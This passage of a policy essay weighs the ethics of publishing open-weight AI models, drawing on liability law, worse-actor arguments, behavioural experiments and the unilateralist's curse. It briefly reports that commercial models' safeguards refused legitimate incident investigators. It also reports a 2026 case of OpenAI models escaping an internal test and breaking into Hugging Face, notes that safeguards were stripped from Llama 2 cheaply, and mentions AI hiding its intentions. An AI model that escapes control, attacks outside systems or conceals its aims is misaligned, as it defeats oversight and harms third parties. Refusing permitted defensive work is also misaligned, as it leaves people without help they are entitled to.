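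Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues studied the first step in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). They asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and question two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without. The original almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained everything needed to get the virus they were seeking, though one person came close. The study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it can't show how much the model added. It does show how cheaply a stranger can undo a developer's precautions. Removing the safeguards cost $200, compared with the estimated $5 million in computing that Meta spent to train the model.

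Gopal and colleagues feared that after a catastrophe, the law would place liability on the unknown person who had altered the model. Victims would be unable to collect damages from that person, and the developer would escape liability because of an alteration it could easily have predicted. Within two days of the release of a smaller Llama 2 model, others had posted versions of it without safeguards.

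The researchers proposed treating developers somewhat like owners of nuclear power plants, who have to pay for damage regardless of fault. A developer that published its weights, or let them leak, would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it. It would also have to buy insurance, with premiums that rose with the danger. Because liability wouldn't depend on finding someone to blame, the scheme suits cases where the culprit has vanished. Its weak point is pricing the insurance, because insurers would have to estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, and nobody has good figures for that.

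The European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote, has since become law. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Judging by cost, the person who spent $200 modifying Llama 2 used about one 25,000th of the original's computing power. Even above the threshold, the duties cover only the modification. The original developer keeps its own duties, and if its model is among the most powerful, it must assess and reduce large-scale risks even when it publishes the weights.

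The Act imposes duties and fines but has no general scheme for compensating victims. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the original maker's liability if the product was defective. Courts have yet to decide whether removable safeguards make a model defective.

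### Giving up control

*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) gives the most developed argument on this subject by someone who runs an open-source project. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for building websites. He thinks that if someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent site, the site's owner is responsible and the project isn't. But the project controls how it handles security flaws, so it is responsible for preparing fixes and warning users. He divides responsibility for AI in the same way. Model developers answer for testing and for the decision to release, companies that build products answer for what those products can do without permission, and users answer for deliberate misuse.

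Giving up control can make an open-weight developer more responsible at the moment of release, though the developer might take this principle to mean that its responsibility ends with the upload. Suppose a woman lends her car to a neighbour who is plainly drunk, and he crashes it. She couldn't stop him once he had driven away, but it would be absurd for her to say that she therefore has no responsibility for the crash. She had control while she held the keys, and she knew that handing them over would end it. Lending him the car would have been less reckless if she could have switched off the engine from her phone.

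A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model, so it has to be more careful beforehand than one that can still switch its model off. It has no duty to recall the model afterwards, because it can't have a duty to do the impossible. But it can't use that inability to excuse its decision to publish them, because it still had a choice then.

Buytaert accepts part of this, writing that if a model made mass killing much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. He would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was dangerous enough to justify this. His second condition is sensible for a government, since a ban that only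 moves the download to another country achieves little. But even if a ban on a model would be useless, it doesn't follow that the company releasing it is blameless.

He also mentions that many American states hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. A bar that left its taps running unattended couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had looked drunk. A releaser that says it never sees its customers is in a similar position, because it chose a method of distribution that prevents it from seeing them.

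Other open-source developers disagree about how far their responsibility extends. Under the Open Source Initiative's standard definition, a licence may not forbid particular uses of a program, while the Hippocratic License, which the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote in 2019, forbids uses that violate human rights. That September, the programmer Seth Vargo deleted some of his code when he learned that a company using it, Chef, had a contract with the US immigration authorities. Chef soon restored the code from a copy. Vargo had lost control of it when he published it, though the protest helped persuade Chef not to renew the contract. The even split that Solaiman reported among language researchers suggests AI specialists are no closer to agreement.

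### Adults and their own crimes

Some people will find this too hard on releasers. Adults decide for themselves whether to commit crimes, and on this view society should treat those decisions as their own. Holding a publisher responsible for a stranger's attack ignores the stranger's choice to carry it out. It also lets the worst users determine what everyone else may have, since almost anything useful can help a criminal. And it can ruin a small company that has to pay for an enormous disaster after one careless decision.

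These are good reasons to be lenient about general knowledge and ordinary tools, but they are much weaker for a ready-made means of killing people. In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon influentially defended letting adults hear arguments and judge for themselves, even when some will be persuaded to do harm. But he also imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers an easy way to make nerve gas in a kitchen. He thought the law could stop the man from handing out the recipe, just as it could stop him from handing out the gas. People who hear an argument for violence still have to decide whether it is a good one, whereas the recipe gives no reason to kill and only enables people who already want to.

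The principle that adults answer for their own crimes is also compatible with blaming the releaser. Under that principle the attacker is fully responsible for the attack, but as with Fischer's two gunmen, one person's full responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. The releaser usually deserves far less blame than the attacker, but it is still responsible for making the means available to anyone who wanted them. It has to show that this was reasonable given what it could have known about who would use them.

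## Releasing first to help defenders or forestall a worse releaser

Some people who release a dangerous capability claim that doing so makes the world safer. They may think that defenders need it to keep up with attackers, or that someone less careful will release it if they don't (the worse-actor argument). People often add these claims to "it would have happened anyway", but both claims contradict step 3 of the inevitability argument, because a release that makes no difference can't make anyone safer.

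If a release improves matters, the releaser has a justification and doesn't need an excuse. But anyone who takes credit for a release's good results is also responsible for bad ones. If a company publishes a model to help hospitals defend themselves, and extortion gangs get more use from it than hospitals do, the company can't then claim that its release changed nothing.

### Captain Responsible and Captain Reckless

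In 2014 the philosopher Scott Wisor described what he called the moral problem of worse actors. In one of his examples, Captain Responsible receives an order to raid a village that he doesn't consider a serious threat. If he refuses, Captain Reckless will lead the raid. Captain Responsible expects the raid to kill a handful of people if he leads it and hundreds if Captain Reckless does.

Wisor thinks Captain Responsible may be allowed to lead a raid that would normally be wrong, but only under strict conditions. A worse leader, Captain Reckless, must intend to lead it if he doesn't, and must be likely to do much more harm. Captain Responsible must be able to foresee both easily and reliably. Only one of them must be able to lead the raid, so that by leading it he stops Captain Reckless from doing so. Wisor sets aside cases in which the harms add up, such as arms sales in a war zone, where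 each dealer's weapons arm more fighters.

Doing slightly less harm than a replacement would isn't enough reason to do the harm oneself. Wisor finds it absurd that an officer might have to lead a massacre of 1,000 villagers because his deputy would kill the same 1,000 and also break somebody's finger. He finds it equally absurd to ignore enormous consequences, such as if George, the reluctant chemist in Williams's example, refused the weapons job and his replacement's work killed hundreds of millions of people.

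Refusing can backfire in real life too. Around 2000, the Canadian company Talisman was a partner in an oil venture in Sudan, whose government spent the revenue on a civil war. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to the Indian company ONGC, which the campaigners had less influence over. The Canadian government, which had regularly raised human rights with Sudan, also lost influence there.

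Opponents of abolishing the British slave trade also used this kind of argument in Parliament in the 1790s, warning that other nations would take over Britain's share. The prime minister, William Pitt, replied that France was busy with a rebellion in its Caribbean colony and that other countries lacked the capital. He then asked how such an evil could ever end if every nation waited for all the others to agree.

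One worry Wisor considers about accepting the argument is uncertainty about what the worse actor would do. He would give the argument less weight as that uncertainty grows, without dropping it entirely. If there were a 40% chance that another backer would replace American aid to an abusive government and wreck promising peace talks, he would still take that into account, because the result could be decades of fighting. This is sensible, but it gives releasers a reason to exaggerate how bad their rivals are, since a dangerous enough rival can justify a release even when that rival is unlikely to release the capability.

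The other worry is that people who can excuse themselves by pointing to a worse competitor have a reason to keep one around. Wisor doesn't think this is a severe problem, because people already use the excuse and the duties he attaches to it should make such situations rarer.

Those duties exist because, on his view, the act remains objectionable even when it is permissible. He describes three of them:

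- **Expressive:** the person should say publicly that the act is bad and that they would rather nobody did it, which gives others a standard for judging what they do next.
- **Regulatory:** they should do it as carefully as possible and work for rules that would spare people the same choice in future.
- **Compensatory:** they should bear a considerable share of the cost of compensating the victims.

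A company that publishes a model to forestall a worse one would therefore have to admit what misuse it expects and remove the most dangerous abilities it can. It would also have to support rules that bind itself as well as its rivals, and help pay for the damage. Wisor would also look at the company's record. He thinks a company that keeps signing contracts with abusive governments, each time citing some unnamed competitor who would be worse, doesn't really recognise that anything is wrong with those contracts.

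### Displacing a worse supplier

British ministers made a version of the worse-actor argument about the war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia's bombing killed many civilians. In 2019 Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, wrote that if Britain stopped selling arms to the Saudis, it would lose its influence over them. Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, points out that a backup supplier would probably then step in and gain influence of its own. Ministers therefore had to show that Britain restrained the Saudis more than the backup supplier would have. He calls such a policy substitution intervention, because one country replaces another's weapons or influence with its own.

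Christensen thinks contributing to a wrong can be justified when it keeps someone else from making a more harmful contribution. In his example, a terrorist is running towards a crowded market, and only Chris is in a good position to shoot him. Shooting would be wrong because Chris would probably hit too many bystanders. Anne knows that Ben will throw Chris a gun unless she throws hers first, and hers is more accurate. If she throws it, she contributes to a wrongful shooting, but fewer bystanders are likely to be hurt.

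Britain's case was much weaker. Christensen puts the burden of proof on anyone who sells to an oppressive government, and that burden is heavier when the supplier doesn't know who would sell instead. If France would certainly replace Britain and would impose almost no limits on the Saudis, Britain would only have to be slightly stricter than France. If the replacement might be Australia, which might be fairly strict, Britain would have to be stricter than that to be sure of improving matters.

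Ministers also have to subtract the harm British sales do. Besides the lower prices and lost influence over other sellers that Christensen describes elsewhere, the sales undermine the Arms Trade Treaty, which Britain has ratified. They also signal to the Saudis that a brutal regime can behave as it likes. Other countries' sales send the same signal, and Britain's adds to theirs rather than replacing it. Christensen thinks merely offering weapons sends this signal.

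He adds that if the sales did give Britain influence, Britain would have a greater duty to use it, because people who can rescue others without unreasonable sacrifice ought to do so. He concludes that the sales were unjustified, since the Saudis went on bombing civilians and Britain could point to little that its influence had achieved.

Anne's plan works because Chris will use only one gun. If he could collect both and choose the deadlier one, Anne would achieve nothing by throwing him a safer gun. People who download AI models can collect several and choose the most dangerous one.

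An extension of the earlier invented example shows how much this matters. A company could publish a model that would cause 100 units of harm a year. In six months, a rival plans to publish a more dangerous one that would cause 150. If both are public, attackers choose the rival's, so the harm is 150 a year. Over five years, the totals are:

| What happens | Harm over five years |
|---|---|
| Only the rival publishes | 4.5 × 150 = 675 |
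| The company publishes and the rival gives up | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| Both publish | 0.5 × 100 + 4.5 × 150 = 725 |

If the rival is sure to publish unless the company publishes first, publishing reduces the expected harm as long as it has more than about a 22% chance of making the rival give up. But a little doubt about the rival makes the worse-actor argument much harder to sustain. If there is a 20% chance that the rival would never have published, the expected harm from holding back falls to 0.8 × 675, or 540 units, and the company needs about a 78% chance of stopping a rival that would otherwise have gone ahead.

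### The man who left Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that German scientists would build the bomb for Hitler. He was a Pole working in Liverpool when Germany invaded his country in 1939. He hoped that the threat of retaliation with an Allied bomb would stop Hitler from using a German one, though he didn't expect it to stop the Germans from building one.

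Rotblat moved to Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, in early 1944. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project and asked to leave. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Most of his colleagues kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and they tested the first bomb about ten weeks later.

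In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled why other scientists had stayed on the project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others feared for their careers. In his view, most of those who stayed weren't troubled by moral scruples and were happy to let other people decide.

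Some of those who stayed may have had a good reason. Ending the war with Japan was a serious aim, and a scientist could honestly have changed his mind about what the bomb was for. But that justification had to rest on facts other than the threat of a German bomb. A project can easily outlive the danger that persuaded people to join, as it did for Rotblat's colleagues, who by then had spent years on the work and were close to a test.

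One project can't establish how often this happens, and Rotblat was describing other people's motives forty years later. He also left quietly. By his account, he agreed to let colleagues believe he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so they never had to respond to his real reason. He later spoke out and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. That was close to what Wisor means by expressive and regulatory duties.

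Rotblat's original reasoning had a weakness too. He came to think that the threat of retaliation wouldn't have deterred Hitler. If so, an Allied bomb would not have reduced the harm, even though the threat from a worse actor was real.

### Models for defenders

The companies that signed NVIDIA's letter of 24 July 2026 argue mainly that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also consider it dangerous to depend on a few closed models, because attackers can breach or misuse those too, and outsiders may not notice when something goes wrong. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed after the letter first appeared.

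They got a good example that month, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried commercial models, which were Anthropic's Opus and Fable according to Fortune (2026), but the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which kept the passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company, and did in hours what would usually take days.

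Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 about a month earlier, so this is a clear case of a release helping a defender. The attack came from a company that keeps its most advanced models closed, which supports the signatories' point that closed models can fail dangerously.

The case doesn't show how much defenders need public weights. Hugging Face had specialists and hardware that most victims lack, and it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". AI companies could approve investigators in advance and relax safeguards for them, but the investigators would still have to send sensitive data to an outside company. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, acknowledges that what makes open models useful to defenders can also help attackers.

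Attackers are using open models. In October, CrowdStrike researchers reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. CrowdStrike, a security company, signed the July letter, so it evidently doesn't think such attacks defeat the case for open models. Neither its findings nor Hugging Face's experience can show whether open models prevent more attacks than they enable.

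Equal models may not give attackers and defenders equal chances, either. An attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a bank has to fix all the serious ones without breaking its own systems. *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026) reports that in November 2026 bank executives and National Security Agency officials privately gave Congress an explanation for failures at American banks, Microsoft and the aviation authority. They said that AI was finding so many flaws that organisations were installing large numbers of fixes at once, which could overload their systems.

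JPMorgan Chase publicly cited software errors, Microsoft a technical defect and the agency routine maintenance, so the rush to install fixes may not have caused the failures. If it did, finding flaws was no longer defenders' main problem, and a model better at finding them would have helped attackers more than defenders.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, combined the defender argument with a warning about China in an essay on 10 August. His biggest fear is that one company or government will control the most powerful AI. He compared this to a courtroom, where a superintelligent lawyer would give one side a huge advantage, but not if everyone had one (Khaosod English, *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?*, 2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that he also warned that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign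 models race ahead.

It is reasonable to fear concentrated power, and some supporters of open models worry about it more than about security. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. But spreading power doesn't require publishing the most dangerous models. Customers who can download a good model some months behind the best can already avoid depending on one supplier.

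The courtroom comparison is less convincing. Two equally good lawyers argue before a judge under rules that give each side time to answer, but someone who releases a virus doesn't have to wait for the other side to prepare. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that the law-abiding majority would reliably cancel out everyone else. He notes that a stable nuclear strategy was hard enough to work out with two main players.

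Zuckerberg makes an exception for biology. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* reports that he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment where there are biological risks. Wroe replies that if the most dangerous use needs an exception, the strategy can't be very reliable against hacking. That goes too far, because defenders can sometimes fix software in days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer. A more serious problem is that a general-purpose model comes as one file, so everyone who downloads it to defend a network also gets the dangerous biology unless the developer has removed it.

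Meta had faced this problem a few months earlier. In April, it kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that early training had "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology, according to telecomlive.in. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rated a version with stronger reasoning as moderate risk or lower, but only for use within Meta's own AI service, where the company keeps control.

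On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish a version of Muse Spark, which it did on 15 October. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that this version can run on two powerful desktop computers. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training and that the model passed the company's release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

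Meta can change its mind without being inconsistent, since a company can make a model safer or find that an early test was too pessimistic. But a warning from a Chinese competitor can't by itself show that a biological risk has gone away. To justify the reversal, Meta would have to show what changed in the model and that the change remains after outsiders retrain it.

### Biology and testing before release

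Anthropic's Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks it would be pointless to forbid American businesses to use Chinese models, because the ban would not cover most terrorists.

He disagrees with the signatories' view that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while even a very fast defence would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that rushed out vaccines against Covid-19. A model might help design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions.

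This argument is strong if the first part is true, but Amodei offers it as a worry rather than a finding. The randomised trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to beginners in the laboratory. He therefore wants governments to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in hacking and biology and for loss of control. He admits that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree.

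Rules that slowed open competitors could benefit Anthropic, though Amodei denies that this is his aim and the tests would apply to his company too. Testing would at least replace general claims about openness with evidence about a particular model. In August, the White House was preparing to include open-weight models in its voluntary tests for hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). That was a small step toward such testing, but it would not address the danger that worries Amodei most.

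### Waiting for a small disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that open-weight models will remain sustainable, but he would wait for the first small harm before trying to restrict them. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, so campaigners should fight for early action only when reacting would be too late. He makes an exception for superintelligent AI that turns against people, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

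He expects hacking with open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, after which governments will act. Biological attacks scare him more, but most terrorists who attempt them are incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of incidents, the median number of deaths from attacks by people outside governments is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack would be enough to cause a panic.

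Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI helps attackers a little and the time it helps them enormously. If serious attempts happen at random about once every five years, and AI takes two years to go from doubling their effect to multiplying it by a thousand, there is about a two-thirds chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in those two years. Alexander replies that AI will also make attempts more common. If they became four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would drop to about one in five, which is still high for a danger of this size.

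A warning would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded. Alexander's plan works only if the models already public at the time of the first small attack can't be used for a much bigger one.

In any case, his advice is mainly for campaigners, who have limited political influence and might waste it on a fight they would lose. A company can withhold its own model without winning that fight.

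### What the releaser has to show

A releaser can claim to be forestalling someone worse only if a real rival is about to release something more dangerous, not just equally dangerous. In July David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. This argument from replaceability may count against a restriction that achieves nothing, but it doesn't show that removing the restriction would make anyone safer. The releaser should be able to say who the rival is, when it is likely to publish and why its version would be worse.

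The release also has to displace the rival's release or reduce its harm. Public releases rarely displace each other because both can circulate, but they can compete for customers. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. A better American open model might win Revolut back, which seems to be what Zuckerberg wants, but it would do little to stop criminals, who can keep using the Chinese models. Publishing first can reduce the harm from a rival's release by giving defenders time to fix flaws, but only if they can use that time better than attackers do.

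If a less risky method would bring the same benefit, the releaser should choose it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive work without releasing it to the public. Such programmes can leave out small organisations, such as local hospitals, which is a fair reason to widen them. It is a reason to publish the weights only if the excluded defenders could use them and would gain more than the attackers who get them at the same time.

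Finally, the releaser has to stop using the justification when the facts change, as Rotblat did. The situation with Chinese rivals began to change in the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson report that in October China's commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, with possible limits on the overseas use of "world-leading" models. Alibaba then unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, and anyone who has DeepSeek's older models can still use them, so Chinese rivals remain. But a company can no longer assume that Chinese developers will publish everything they build. Meta can't take back the model it published on 15 October, but it can check whether its argument about China is still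 true before it publishes the next one.

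## How believing in inevitability makes a release more likely

Step 2 of the inevitability argument is a prediction that rivals will soon release the same capability, and the rivals may be making the same prediction about the releaser. If each company releases the capability because it expects the others to, all their predictions come true, even if each would have held back had it expected the others to do so. The prediction can therefore be accurate even though the release was not inevitable.

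### Ten euros or a mouse

Economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech studied this excuse in "Morals and Markets" (2013) by offering people money to let a healthy mouse die. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes the three versions of the experiment. Some people decided alone whether to take €10, some had to agree on a price with a buyer, and some traded in a market of seven buyers and nine sellers. Just over 45% of those who decided alone let their mouse die, compared with about 76% in the larger market. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk connected this result with the saying "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

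That explanation is plausible, but the traders also haggled and faced the choice several times. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that the gap disappeared when other economists let people who decided alone repeat the choice too.

A later experiment, reported in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), tested the excuse more directly. In it, 124 people decided alone between €10 and the life of one mouse, and another 128 decided in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Each group member chose between €10 and nothing without knowing what the others were choosing, and if even one person took the money, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% of people took the money, compared with 46.0% of those who decided alone. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25.

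Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation. Suppose saving the eight mice is worth €50 to someone. Refusing costs her €10 for certain but saves the mice only if the other seven people refuse too. If the chance of that is *p*, refusing is worth 50*p* to her, so she should refuse only if *p* is above 20%. If the decision were hers alone, *p* would be 1 and she would refuse. A few people who would take the money anyway can therefore lead people with stronger scruples to take it too. The participants' answers fit this account. The less likely they thought it was that all the others would refuse, the more often they took the money. But about 18% of those who were certain they couldn't save the mice refused.

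Every mouse in every group died, mostly because the rules required only one person to take the money for all of a group's mice to be killed. Even if each person had been only 46% likely to take it, a group of eight would have had about a 0.7% chance (0.54⁸) of sparing its mice.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer in place of the mice. People deciding alone chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation, and 39.7% took the €10. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a €120 donation, 58.3% took the €10. All the groups, and 79 of the 121 people deciding alone, then got an unexpected second round. The people deciding alone behaved much as before, but the selfish share in the groups rose by 12.5 percentage points, because members had learned that somebody had cancelled the first donation.

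Other groups chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Of those who went first, 43.3% kept the money in the first round, close to the figure for people deciding alone, and 76.7% did in the second. Once anyone had cancelled the donation, nearly everyone after them kept the money too.

These results support the idea that expecting others to do harm makes people readier to do it. But better information may not make people more restrained, because most participants greatly overestimated their chance of saving the donation. The pessimists were closer to the truth, and what restraint there was depended on the optimists' mistake. The participants were mostly students playing anonymously for €10. A company has far more to gain, but it also has a reputation to protect and can talk to its rivals before it decides.

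### Whether a norm can block the excuse

A strong norm against releasing dangerous capabilities could weaken the excuse if people use it less when everyone agrees that the act is wrong. The economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir ran experiments on what they call the replacement excuse. In their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classified the selfish act as immoral, but without such a norm they acted more selfishly if somebody else could take the opportunity instead. In the version published under the same title in 2023, they say only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

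Ziegler and colleagues give a good reason for that caution. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation towards measles vaccines. In two of the markets, each trader could make only a fixed number of trades, so someone who held back saved some donations. Participants in those markets made 75.5% and 78.3% of the trades that completely selfish people would have made. In a third market, any trader could take over the trades that others declined, and the figure rose to 99%. The last few trades were worth only €0.20 to the buyer and seller together, yet 83% of participants tried to make them.

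People in all three markets rated cancelling a donation for €1 as about equally inappropriate, so they still accepted the norm even when they stopped following it. When the researchers led some traders to believe that many others were trading, those traders traded more. This is the best evidence in these studies that the belief itself changes behaviour.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Participants in the vaccine markets called such trades only "somewhat" inappropriate on average, and they might have followed a stronger norm. But researchers who want to discourage dangerous releases shouldn't rely on disapproval alone, especially when any one of many companies can supply the whole world by uploading a file.

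### The most optimistic lab decides

A release can become likely even if nobody uses the excuse and everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most think publishing the work would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Bostrom and his co-authors call this problem the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any member of a group can act alone and each relies on their own judgement of what is best for everyone.

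Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of *N* labs has an independent chance *p* of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With ten labs and a 10% chance for each, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The 65% includes each lab's own 10%, so a lab that cites it as proof that the capability is coming anyway is counting the chance that it will publish the capability itself. The chance that at least one of the other nine will publish is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If the lab publishes, it raises the chance of a release from 61% to 100%. If it commits never to publish, it lowers the chance from 65% to 61%, and if five of the ten labs do so, the chance falls to 41%. A release is therefore likely, but one lab's choice still changes the probability.

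Believing that a release is inevitable can make it more likely. If the ten labs hear that a release is 65% likely and each becomes a little less careful, so that its own chance of releasing rises from 10% to 15%, the chance that at least one of them does so rises to 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real labs don't decide independently, which is why their beliefs about each other matter.

The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to win and then lose money. Similarly, the lab that releases a dangerous capability tends to be the one that most underestimates the harm. Suppose the labs' estimates of a harmful release's value are scattered evenly around the truth, and each lab has a 16% chance of mistaking the release for a beneficial one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with just four labs,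 the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about half.

A lab that is the only one wanting to publish should therefore treat the others' restraint as evidence that the release is harmful. In an invented example, a lab initially thinks a release is equally likely to be harmful or safe. Its tests pass a harmful release 10% of the time and a safe one 60% of the time. The release passes, so the chance of harm falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. The lab then learns that the release failed equally good tests at three other labs. The probability of one pass and three failures is 0.1 × 0.9³ if the release is harmful and 0.6 × 0.4³ if it is safe, so the chance of harm rises to about 65%.

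Other labs' restraint is good evidence that a capability is dangerous only if those labs could have released it, considered doing so and held back because of the danger. A company that keeps its model closed so it can charge for access reveals very little about how dangerous the model is.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to counter the curse, under which people in this position become less ready to act alone. They can share their reasons first. If that is impossible or fails, they can demand stronger evidence before acting, or imagine a vote among everyone able to act and follow the likely result, even if they still think the majority is wrong.

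The obvious objection is that many people now admired for acting alone would have lost such a vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that even Bostrom and his co-authors don't claim that history supports their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that earlier societies were often too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone may have done some good.

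The objection is strong for leaks and heresies, but less so for things that spread and can't be recalled. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported one or two dozen rabbits to hunt. Many others could have done this earlier but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and no later vote could undo his decision.

### Three kinds of race

In the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants what is best for the world, but companies also want to win. People often describe their competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Beliefs about the other side therefore don't matter in a true prisoner's dilemma, but they can matter in races that only look like one.

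Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 10. If both wait or both rush, they share it. If only one rushes, it gets the whole prize. Rushing also creates a chance of a disaster in which each lab would lose 100. The type of race depends on how much danger each lab adds by rushing.

| | First to rush adds 2%, second adds 2% | First adds 8%, second adds 2% | First adds 8%, second adds 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
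| Both wait | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| One rushes | 8 for that lab, −2 for the other | 2 for that lab, −8 for the other | 2 for that lab, −8 for the other |
| Both rush | 1 each | −5 each | −11 each |
| A lab's best choice | Rush, whatever the other does | Do what the other does | Wait, whatever the other does |

The left-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. The middle one is an assurance game, in which each lab is willing to wait if it can trust the other to wait. With these numbers, a lab should wait if it thinks the other is more likely than not to wait. Two labs that trust each other both wait and get 5 each, while two that distrust each other both release and lose 5 each. In either case, each lab's expectation about the other proves correct, so step 2 can become true because people believe it. The mouse experiment worked the same way for anyone who valued the mice at more than €10.

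Dangerous releases can easily have this structure, because the first public copy of a capability often causes most of the damage, and a second adds little. If so, a company that says it would hold back if its rivals did could be telling the truth but lack a reason to trust them.

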